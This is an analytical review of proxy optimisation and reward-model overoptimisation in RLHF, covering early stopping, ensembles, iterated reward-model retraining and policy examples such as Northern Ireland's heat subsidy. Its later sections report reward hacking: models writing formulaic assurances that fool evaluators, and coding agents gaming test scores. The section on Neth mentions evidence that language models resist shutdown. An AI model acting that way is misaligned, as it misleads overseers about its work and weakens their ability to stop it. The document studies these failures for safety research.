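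The rule does best from a different start, (3, 3, 3.81), where science has more than its share of resources, none are idle, and u is 9.81. With the exact angle of 35.3 degrees, the rule lets the optimiser move resources out of science and stops it at the best state. For an optimiser that lowers z, the worst objective within that angle of the proxy happens to be true utility itself, so the rule guards against exactly the kind of error that leaving out a feature produces. A bound of 50 degrees, though, would stop the same run when u is 9.83, before most of the gain.

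Calculating the slope requires knowing how far the state has moved, including any movement in z, which the proxy leaves out. In reinforcement learning, recording what the agent does is enough, but in a school, measuring this movement may be as hard as measuring science.

| Procedure | What people must know | What people must control | What it guarantees | True utility in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
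| Fixed proxy | The features in the proxy | Nothing further | No improvement; if the process converges, omitted features end at their minimum | 2.81 |
| Chill optimisation | The features in the proxy; whether true utility is rising or falling | Stopping the optimiser promptly | No long decline within a run; possibly no gain | 8.61 if z cannot be measured |
| Optimal proxy change | Every feature; which are most and least sensitive; the right trade-off between those two | All other features, which must stay fixed | No decline; approaches the best state if u and c have the right shape, trades make enough progress and lower bounds do not block them | Approaches 9.97 |
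| Early stopping | A bound on the angle between proxy and true utility; how far the state moves in every feature | Stopping before the first unsafe step | No decline if the bound is correct and true utility is a weighted sum | 8.61 |

Optimal proxy change does best in the last column only because no other procedure used z. If people can't measure z, they can still apply the method to x and y with z fixed. The optimiser then uses up the idle resources and stops at (3.81, 3.81, 1), the same state as before. In this problem, what people can measure matters more than which of the three procedures they choose.

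### Neth's case against optimal proxy change

Neth argues that optimal proxy change relies on four strong assumptions: people can measure every feature, they know the sensitivities, the optimiser leaves all other features unchanged, and Compactness holds. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

The measurement argument is that any feature may at some point become the most or least sensitive one, so people must in principle be able to measure them all. But people use proxies mainly because measurement is difficult, and Neth asks why anyone who could measure everything would still use one.

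Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a possible answer. In their model, the human sees the whole state but can name only a limited number of features to the robot, which they attribute to engineering and cognitive constraints. An education ministry might survey every subject occasionally and still be unable to run schools by a target with forty parts. A target with two parts, revised after each survey, would then make sense even though everything is measurable.

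This answers why one would use proxies at all, but it doesn't help with features that nobody can measure. In their own example of content recommendation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure. The loss from leaving out such a feature depends on how far it is from its best level. With z stuck at 1, the loss is 1.35. If z were already at 3, dividing the other 22 units equally between x and y would give 9.92, and the loss would be less than 0.05. People who cannot measure z will not know which case they are in.

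Neth's claim that knowing the sensitivities requires measuring true utility seems too strong. Feature i is more sensitive than feature j exactly when moving a small amount of resource from j to i raises true utility. A judge who can tell only whether things are getting better or worse could therefore rank the features by trying such moves, and chill optimisation already assumes such a judge. Finding the most and least sensitive of n features takes at most about 3n/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three features and 148 for a hundred.

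Small trials, however, have small effects, which are hard to detect. When the features use 14, 14 and 2 units, moving one unit from x to z raises true utility by 0.48. After three rounds of trading, the best one-unit move would add only 0.007. If the verdicts come from noisy ratings, detecting the smaller effect takes nearly 5,000 times as many ratings. This difficulty matters less by then, because only about 0.01 of true utility is left to gain and a wrong choice of features loses little.

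A judge can also make up for a wrong trade-off within a pair. Suppose the proxy for the first trade gives z twice the weight it should have. The optimiser then overshoots, and the round ends with true utility at 9.64 instead of 9.81. A judge who stopped the optimiser as soon as true utility began to fall would have ended the round at 9.81. So people could choose the pair roughly, hold the rest fixed and let the judge decide when the trade has gone far enough. They would need much less information than optimal proxy change formally requires.

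People can often leave something alone without measuring it, even though holding features fixed looks impossible if they cannot measure them, as Neth says. A school that moves an hour from reading to science can keep its music teacher, room and timetable as they were without knowing how musical its pupils are. This doesn't rule out indirect effects, such as pupils arriving at music lessons more tired, and a capable optimiser might find many more.

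The damage depends on how large these effects are compared with the gain from a trade. Suppose each round lowers the omitted feature by 0.05. This is 4 per cent of the gain from the first trade in the example, but more than the gain from the third. The requirement that the other features stay fixed therefore matters little while there is a lot to gain, but much more near the best state. Anyone who doubts that it holds has a reason to stop trading early.

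### Does convergence depend on Compactness?

The remaining objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. But convergence does not depend on Compactness, as the earlier discussion of the proof showed. Convergence needs a best feasible state, which the lower bounds already guarantee.

The S-shaped function v = 1/(1 + e^−u) illustrates this. At (3.81, 3.81, 1), v is only about 0.00018 times as sensitive as u to each variable, but it is still seven times as sensitive to z as to x. People therefore choose the same pair, and the trade ends at the same point, even though v is bounded and violates Compactness.

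Even without Compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions would exclude bounded functions, because they also require true utility to be concave. A concave function on the whole space that rises in some direction must fall at least as steeply in the opposite direction, so it has no lower bound. The objection also applies to concavity, which Neth does not mention. Both problems disappear under the weaker condition discussed earlier, which requires only that some smooth, order-preserving transformation of true utility be concave. The function v meets this condition. Neth is right about the theorem as published, but the method does not depend on the assumption Neth criticises.

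### Weaker performance for weaker assumptions

Neth describes chill optimisation as having "weaker performance" than optimal proxy change in exchange for weaker assumptions. The example only partly supports this.

Chill optimisation need not stay at 8.61 either if z is measurable, because people can make z the next proxy after the stop. If the optimiser takes resources equally from x and y, true utility rises until all three features are equal, and the judge stops the run at that best state. If it takes them from x alone, the judge stops it at (3, 3.81, 3), where the first round of optimal proxy change ended. Neither case requires anyone to calculate a sensitivity.

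Optimal proxy change has the advantage of specifying which proxy to use next. People would probably guess correctly with three features, one of them visibly neglected, but with a hundred they might try many bad proxies first. Chill optimisation's weaker performance is best understood as a weaker guarantee, since nothing in the procedure ensures that they ever find a good proxy.

Chill optimisation requires less knowledge. Anyone who knows all the sensitivities, and how much resource has moved between features, can add up the effects and work out whether a small change was good or bad. But knowing whether a change to many features was good or bad isn't enough to work out how sensitive each one is.

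Chill optimisation depends more on timely checks. Suppose the optimiser finishes before anyone checks. Under optimal proxy change from the original start, the first round trades x against z with y held at 3, and ends at (3.46, 3, 3.46) with a true utility of 9.92, however fast the optimiser is. Under chill optimisation with the proxy x + y, true utility has fallen to 2.81 by the time the judge checks. People can recover the initial utility of 7 if they saved a checkpoint and can return to it, but they will have gained nothing.

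A wasteful optimiser causes a similar problem. Suppose it lowers z by 0.3 whenever it raises x and y by 0.1 each. True utility falls from the start, so chill optimisation stops with true utility at 7, although 12 units of resource are unused. An optimiser that could not change z could have raised true utility to 8.61 with the same proxy.

Chill optimisation thus requires less knowledge, but closer monitoring or more luck with the optimiser. This suits a school district, where change is slow and nobody could list all the sensitivities. It suits software less well when the software can change a great deal between checks, particularly if its designers can isolate the parts it should not touch.

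### Several proxies at once

People can also use several proxies together. Neth suggests making sure we do well on all of them, but adds that the set can still miss features nobody can measure.

In the three-feature problem, maximising x alone would drive y and z to −5 and true utility to −5.10. If people instead treat x and y as two proxies and maximise whichever is lower, true utility ends at 2.81. That is almost 8 higher than with x alone, but still far below the starting value of 7 because neither proxy includes z.

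Suppose there are three proxies, x + y, x + z and y + z. Each leaves out a different feature and would end at 2.81 if used alone, as x + y did. Their average is two thirds of true utility, so maximising it leads to the best state. Maximising the lowest of the three also leads there.

But if "doing well on all of them" means that no proxy may ever fall, the process gets stuck at (3.81, 3.81, 1), because raising z from there takes resources from x or y, which lowers x + y. Such a strict rule can keep the process in its current state even when a better one is available.

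Neth cites *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used them together as an ensemble. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement.

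The differences were clearest when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The program generated up to 12,500 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest combined score. True utility, as judged by the larger model, eventually fell when the program used the average, but not when it used the lowest score or the penalty. In reinforcement learning, the latter two methods reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the answer.

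That condition fails when all members make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better if their members differed starting in the first stage of training, not just in the final stage. Even then, some reward exploits survived because every member made similar errors.

More recent theory describes the limit exactly. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain, the error of their average score has variance

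σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

As J grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches ρσ². The panel is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation for a panel of nine language models and found an average of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges of this kind could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, or about 51, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

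*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found the same pattern with more judges. On three tests of language inference, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items, where independent errors would again predict far fewer than one. A majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three tests. The paper notes that the shared disagreements may arise because some items are harder than others, without any common flaw in the models. An optimiser gains from any answer that the whole panel overrates, whatever the reason.

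*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a language model on the average of n reward models, drawn independently from a larger population, approaches the result of training on the population's average as n grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A larger ensemble therefore brings the result closer to the correct one if the population's average is correct, but closer to a biased one if the population has a shared bias.

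People can't tell from the scores alone whether a panel of judges shares an error. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 points. Its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge 3 points too high, and the scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Agreement among the judges is therefore no evidence against a shared error, and disagreement shows only the errors that averaging tends to remove anyway.

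In their experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. Averaging the scores of five judges had a modest benefit. It raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one judge, and reduced how much the score overstated the answer's quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain average. The model rarely solved the problems, so these numbers may not carry over to stronger models.

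In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested an ensemble under much longer optimisation. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and rewarded it when evaluator models judged its answers correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept growing. The model had learned to write formulaic assurances that its answer was right. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrasings that most of them accepted.

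Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy. A little information about what the evaluators had been missing helped more than three additional evaluators did. Similarly, in the three-feature problem, one proxy that includes z helps more than any number of proxies built only from x and y.

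## Early stopping and reward-model retraining in language models

Language models are convenient for testing early stopping and reward-model retraining because researchers can easily restore a checkpoint. This has let them measure how true utility rises and falls, and what happens when they replace the proxy.

### Training against a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If R(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, it predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability

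1 / (1 + e^(R(y′) − R(y))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model was trained only on the original model's answers. As further training changes the language model's answers, the reward model scores text unlike anything in its data, and its errors can grow. In chill optimisation, people would regularly compare the latest answers with those of the best checkpoint so far. If the newer answers were worse, they would restore that checkpoint, collect comparisons that include the worse answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimising.

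The new comparisons provide a routine way to look for a better proxy, which Neth's rule lacks. Nobody has to identify the feature that the old reward model left out. If that model overrated long answers, for example, people will prefer shorter ones in the new comparisons, and the next reward model can learn from those preferences.

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a language model by its KL divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

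### The rise and fall of the gold score

Plotting a full curve of true utility would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, whose score served as true utility. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.

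They optimised the small reward models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

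The gain from best-of-n sampling peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The best-of-n gain falls back to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

The formulas also give the cost of stopping at the wrong moment.

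| Distance d, compared with the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| 20% short | 96% | 98% |
| 20% too far | 96% | 98% |
| Double | 0% | 61% |

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for 20 per cent too long loses about 2 per cent of the gain. This helps a judge with noisy ratings, because a decline is hardest to detect just after the peak, where missing it does the least damage.

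### Why a fitted peak may not carry over

The distance at which true utility peaks depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons led to less overoptimisation, and that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was barely better than chance. Fitting the formula once and stopping every later run at the same distance would save many ratings, but that distance may be too long for a worse reward model and needlessly short for a better one.

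The exponential in the reinforcement learning formula makes the location of its peak sensitive to small errors in α/β. If the ratio is 3, the peak is at a distance of 7.4. Someone who overestimates the ratio by 10 per cent will stop at 10.0 and lose about 5 per cent of the gain, which is tolerable. An overestimate of a third moves the stopping point to 20.1, which loses the whole gain.

A given KL distance also means different things for different optimisers. In a post on best-of-n sampling, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of about 60,000 to get that far. But 10 nats is not a safe limit for best-of-n sampling, which uses much less KL divergence for the same improvement and peaks at a smaller distance. Gao and colleagues warn against using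 KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The size of the language model mattered less, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold model is another reason for caution. It is similar in design to the proxies, and Gao and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation. The method also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

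In a new setting, people still need some measurements of true utility to fit α and β. A few early measurements might be enough to forecast the peak, and the judge could use that forecast to decide when to start looking more closely.

### Reward models with several parts

Developers often add up the scores of several reward models, each for a different quality. Suppose rewarding politeness stops being useful after 1,000 steps and rewarding accuracy after 3,000. Stopping at 1,000 misses later gains in accuracy, stopping at 3,000 makes the model too polite, and stopping in between does some of both.

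Moskovitz and colleagues studied this problem with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. When they optimised either reward alone, their evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak the "proxy point". Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of values when optimising both differed from the two separate proxy points, so testing each reward alone is not enough to find where to stop.

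Their remedy replaces the stopping time with a target for each reward. The most successful version keeps the language model as close as possible to the original while requiring every reward to equal its proxy point. During training, the program raises each reward's weight while that reward is below its target and lowers it while the reward is above, and the weight can become negative. In the example, training would hold politeness at its 1,000-step level while accuracy continued to improve.

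This method beat a fixed weighting, and its results held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too low or too high made the results worse. Finding the targets initially took ten training runs with repeated evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets within a single run, by evaluating several pairs and moving towards the better ones. This saved much computation, but the search sometimes found only a locally best pair. They tested it with just two rewards.

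Proxy points require information from earlier runs, much as Karwowski and colleagues' angle bound requires prior knowledge of the proxy's error. If the next run exploits the reward differently, true utility may peak at a different reward value. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) allowed for this in its version of the method by repeating the search and using the most conservative proxy point.

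### Why a KL penalty is not a stop

Many RLHF runs subtract from the reward a penalty equal to λ times the KL divergence from the original model. In theory, the run settles where one more nat of divergence would add only λ to the proxy reward, a point that doesn't depend on true utility. The run settles past the peak of true utility if λ is too small and never reaches it if λ is too large.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the run settle earlier, so they compare its effect on the gold score to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

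The comparison with early stopping fails when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t², so that rewards above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers. A new policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. If it instead gave answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the same gain would require only about 0.00015 nats.

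If those rare answers score highly only because of errors, true utility is no better than before training, even though the reward would be much higher and the KL divergence would be small. A judge who compared the models from before and after training would at least find no improvement.

Kwa and colleagues show only that such policies exist, and add that whether training finds one depends on how the optimiser behaves. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched one of these models directly for text with an extreme reward. Producing the highest-reward text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.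 However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true utility, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

Bounding the reward limits how much any one answer can raise the average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as its reward the predicted probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so changing one answer in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average. The bound does not help if the reward model consistently scores the wrong answers higher.

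### Several rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k. At the distance where a single run would peak, two rounds would gain 69 per cent more than one, and four rounds 139 per cent more. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, and did not test the prediction.

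Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters. A gold reward model with seven billion parameters again stood in for people. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, using answers from the latest language model, then trained a new reward model and optimised it for 6,000 steps. They varied what each round took over from earlier ones:

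- **Comparisons:** only the newest, a sample from all rounds, or all of them.
- **Reward models:** only the newest, an ensemble of all of them, or a single model with their averaged parameters.
- **Language model:** the latest one, a mixture of the latest one and its starting point, or the original.

The decline shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, when training restarted from the original model, the score stayed positive at high divergences regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Keeping all comparisons worked best. Improvements were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

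Results depended heavily on which language model each round started from. Restarting from the original every time was the most reliable option. When training continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The mixture improved steadily, but its worst runs did not recover.

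This supports returning to a checkpoint before rebuilding, because a better reward model did not repair the damage from the old one. The most reliable version also used the failed run, gathering comparisons from the overoptimised model's answers without training that model further. Comparisons collected only from a good checkpoint may include few of the answers that the old reward model overrated.

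The study does not fully test chill optimisation, because every round ran for all 6,000 steps regardless of the gold score. Restarting from the original model also discards everything the earlier training achieved. Restarting from the peak might have kept those gains and avoided the damage. Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping matters for the versions that build on earlier language models.

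Repeatedly retraining a reward model may never produce a stable one. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimising it and then retraining on the resulting answers produces the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition because a slight change in scores can make a very different kind of answer score highest. Even a stable reward model may not be the one that would lead to the best answers.

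The experiment evaluated 2,000 answers every 300 steps, or about 160,000 over four rounds. A company using human judges would have to rely on far fewer evaluations.

### Updating the reward model while training continues

People can keep updating the reward model throughout the run instead of waiting for a decline. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for training a nine-billion-parameter language model, using a larger model to simulate human choices. The offline schedule collected all comparisons from the original language model before training. A periodic schedule collected new comparisons after every 25,600 choices and retrained the language model and reward model from their starting points. The online schedules updated both models after every 64 choices.

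Periodic and online updating both did better than the offline schedule. The best online version also collected comparisons of the answers its reward model was most uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the offline schedule's result with 200,000.

The performance of earlier online methods eventually fell sharply, even though they kept updating the reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried returning to a checkpoint from before the decline and tried slowing the training, but both worked less well than changing the update rule. The original rule gives the two answers in a pair equal and opposite signals. Their version adds a small positive amount to both signals, which prevented the decline.

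A fall in true utility can therefore come from the optimiser rather than the proxy. Under chill optimisation, people would look for a better reward model, which would probably have been wasted effort in this case. Before rebuilding the proxy, people should check whether a different training setting removes the problem.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure caused by the proxy. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a reward model that sees the correct answer. With a fixed reward model, rewards jumped to nearly the maximum after about 120 steps while accuracy collapsed. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 54.9 per cent before training to 38.9 per cent at the end. When they updated the reward model at every step, average accuracy rose to 58.0 per cent.

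The updates relied on a separate rule-based program to check answers. It accepts only 63 per cent of correct answers, but 96 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct. The reward model learned to score an accepted answer above a corrupted version of it. Training on the program's outputs alone gave 57.5 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require a reward model. The result is evidence for rebuilding the reward model with a reliable source of new information, which many tasks do not have.

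Stopping just before the collapse would also have worked fairly well on one of the five tests. Accuracy with the fixed reward model was then about 58 per cent, roughly what the updated version achieved at the end.

Other methods are meant to improve the proxy without new human judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but gives more weight to answers that the current language model is likely to write. Training then reached a better result, while ordinary training stagnated. This suggests that better use of existing data is sometimes enough to let training continue when it would otherwise have to stop. But reweighting adds no information about how people would judge a kind of answer that never appeared in the comparisons.

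*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the language model's internal states, which change during training. It reports less overoptimisation with little extra computation. Such signals show how the language model has changed, but not whether people like the change, so they do not replace a judge.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the language model's answers while still fitting the human comparisons. The language model can then get high scores only for answers that the comparison data support. According to the paper, a constantly changing reward makes it harder for training to converge.

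### Stopping at the peak in recent runs

The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model scored each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it was well organised. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much scored answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger model's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap model's score kept rising.

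Their remedy leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so the model cannot rely on satisfying any particular one. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
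| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The remedy reduced the late decline but barely changed the peak. Stopping the unmodified run at its peak would have given a better result than letting either modified run continue, especially in science. Picking the highest of many noisy scores slightly overstates the peaks, but noise is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. The stronger judge is itself a language model, so it may have missed some faults in the answers.

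A stopping rule has to find the peak without seeing the rest of the curve. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a patience rule that allows two consecutive declines, using a simulated computing service that trains many models at once. The rule caught 99 per cent of overoptimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of healthy ones.

A rule that stopped every RLHF run halfway caught all the bad runs but also ended about 65 per cent of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss, which the optimiser minimises, caught only 38 per cent of the bad runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too. These comparisons support checking true utility rather than stopping at a fixed time or on a signal from the optimiser.

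The simulation may make the task easier than it is in practice, because its bad runs rise to a single peak and then decline, whereas a real run may dip and recover. The timing of the checks also mattered. With a check after every 15 per cent of the run, a rule that waited for four declines stopped almost no runs, because the simulated runs peaked after the halfway point and few checks remained.

### Reasoning and coding models

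In reasoning tasks, true performance sometimes stops improving without falling. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes two tasks in which accuracy rose sharply on the training problems but stagnated or fluctuated on the test problems. The models had found loopholes in the reward. When there are few possible answers, for example, a model can earn the reward by reaching the correct answer without sound reasoning.

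A rule that waits for a decline might never stop such a run. People could also limit how long training continues without a detectable improvement, and inspect the proxy when the gap between training and test results grows. Otherwise training keeps reinforcing the model's use of the loophole, and the model may fail once someone closes it.

True performance can also level off before it falls. *Countdown-Code* (2026) withheld the true reward from training and used it only for monitoring. Some models began exploiting the proxy after they stopped improving at the real task, and others abandoned correct solutions to exploit it. Most of the models tested did neither and improved at the real task despite the imperfect reward. But resistant models could also begin exploiting the proxy if they were first trained on examples that contained such exploits. The harm from a given proxy can therefore vary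 between models, so a stopping point found for one may not suit another.

Coding agents can exploit a proxy without further training, by revising a program until its test score rises. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that three models exploited the score in roughly 70 to 84 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks. The gap between measured and real improvement widened as the agents took more steps. The early steps appeared to bring most of the real gains, which suggests limiting the number of steps or checking real performance along the way. Real performance may have stayed level while the score rose, so the wider gap does not prove that the programs got worse. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced exploitation only under certain settings, and the benefit did not reliably carry over to other tasks.

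## When optimisation cannot be stopped in time

A judge who correctly detects a decline still needs someone with the power to stop the optimiser. Neth thinks chill optimisation is a plausible remedy in public policy, where a government that notices things getting worse can stop pursuing its target. But Neth adds that there may be legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, and does not model them.

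### A heat subsidy in Northern Ireland

In November 2012, Northern Ireland began paying businesses to switch from conventional to renewable heating. Each business that joined would receive, for 20 years, a fixed sum for every kilowatt-hour of heat it generated. According to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* (2022), the payment for heat from the most common boilers exceeded the cost of producing it. Businesses could therefore make money by generating heat they did not need, which raised the proxy (the amount of renewable heat generated) without replacing any conventional heating.

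The flaw became apparent in early 2015. The government changed the law in September, but it took effect only in November, and applications surged in between. The scheme closed to new applicants in February 2016. Businesses that had joined before the change kept their old terms until 2017, and the later cuts led to court challenges, which had failed by the time of the audit. For part of this period Northern Ireland had no devolved government, so the UK Parliament had to set the tariffs. The Northern Ireland Assembly approved the last law needed to close the scheme only in September 2026 (4ni, *Assembly Approves Final Step To Close Non-Domestic RHI Scheme*, 2026).

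Average monthly heat output fell by 36 per cent between early 2017 and early 2021, and the Northern Ireland Audit Office attributes the fall to the lower tariffs and caps. This suggests that stopping sooner would have saved a good deal, though the fall does not measure the waste, because some of the earlier heat was presumably useful.

The American school-testing law remained in force after it lost support because Congress was years late in amending it and could not agree on how. By 2011 the federal government had concluded that the law encouraged teaching to the test and gave states a reason to lower their standards. The US Department of Education (2013) therefore offered states waivers that let them use several measures of progress, in effect creating a new proxy while the old one was still law.

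### Neth on AI systems

Neth also finds chill optimisation plausible for AI, where stopping means switching the system off. This assumes that the system will let people switch it off, and Neth says it might not. Some evidence suggests that current language models resist shutdown, though Neth considers it unclear how much of this is role-play. Even so, Neth judges getting AI systems to accept shutdown "arguably more tractable" than constructing an optimal proxy for each state.

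Neth also uses proxy failure to help explain known faults of language models, such as flattering users and secretly exploiting the rewards in coding tasks. Neth treats benchmarks for intelligence as proxies too. When an AI system passes one, sceptics often reply that the test did not capture what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often reasonable, because a system that passes without general intelligence shows how the proxy is imperfect.

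Stopping a policy or an AI system in time is harder than replacing a benchmark, which is easy because nobody has to switch anything off. Stopping in time requires that the process moves slowly compared with how often people check it, that people can undo the harm, and that the optimiser does not resist.

### How long a stop takes

The earlier bound on how far true utility can fall before a check, L·v·(h + D), assumes the optimiser stops as soon as the judge objects. If stopping takes a further time r, the bound becomes L·v·(h + D + r). In the heat scheme, r was about ten months for new applicants and around two years for existing ones. In the two-feature example with quarterly checks and no delay in seeing the harm, a ten-month response time raises the bound from 0.42 to about 1.8.

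The heat scheme also shows that v can change. Few businesses joined at first, and the scheme was under budget. Applications rose as more people learned they could profit, then surged when the stop was announced in advance, which gave applicants a deadline to beat. Anyone who had set the time between checks based on the first two years would have checked too rarely.

A limit set at the start avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. Great Britain's version of the scheme had a tiered tariff, which pays less per unit once a boiler has produced a certain amount of heat, but Northern Ireland left this out. Lawmakers can also give a policy an expiry date, so that it ends rather than continues if they disagree. This works only if the policy lapses on that date, and the school-testing law was still in force years after it was due for renewal.

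Software can usually be halted much faster than a law, but it can also change things much faster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's speed condition concerns how long a stop takes relative to how quickly the optimiser does damage, so a one-second stop is too slow if the damage takes a tenth of a second.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Suppose each round of optimisation adds 0.1 to true utility, until one round permanently lowers it by 6. That loss cancels the gains from 60 rounds. Even if the judge has been right every time and stops the optimiser immediately, the loss has already happened, and people cannot return to the last checkpoint.

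Suppose instead that each round has a probability p of causing this loss and otherwise adds 0.1. On average, a round is worth running only if 0.1 × (1 − p) > 6p, so p must be below 1 in 61. The gains shrink as the process approaches the best state, but the risk may not. When a round adds only 0.01, p must be below 1 in 601.

A good record is weak evidence that the risk is this low. Even if p were 4.9 per cent, three times the acceptable level, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of completing 60 rounds without a loss. It would take about 180 rounds without a loss to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 61. Each new proxy also sends the optimiser in a new direction, where the old record may not apply.

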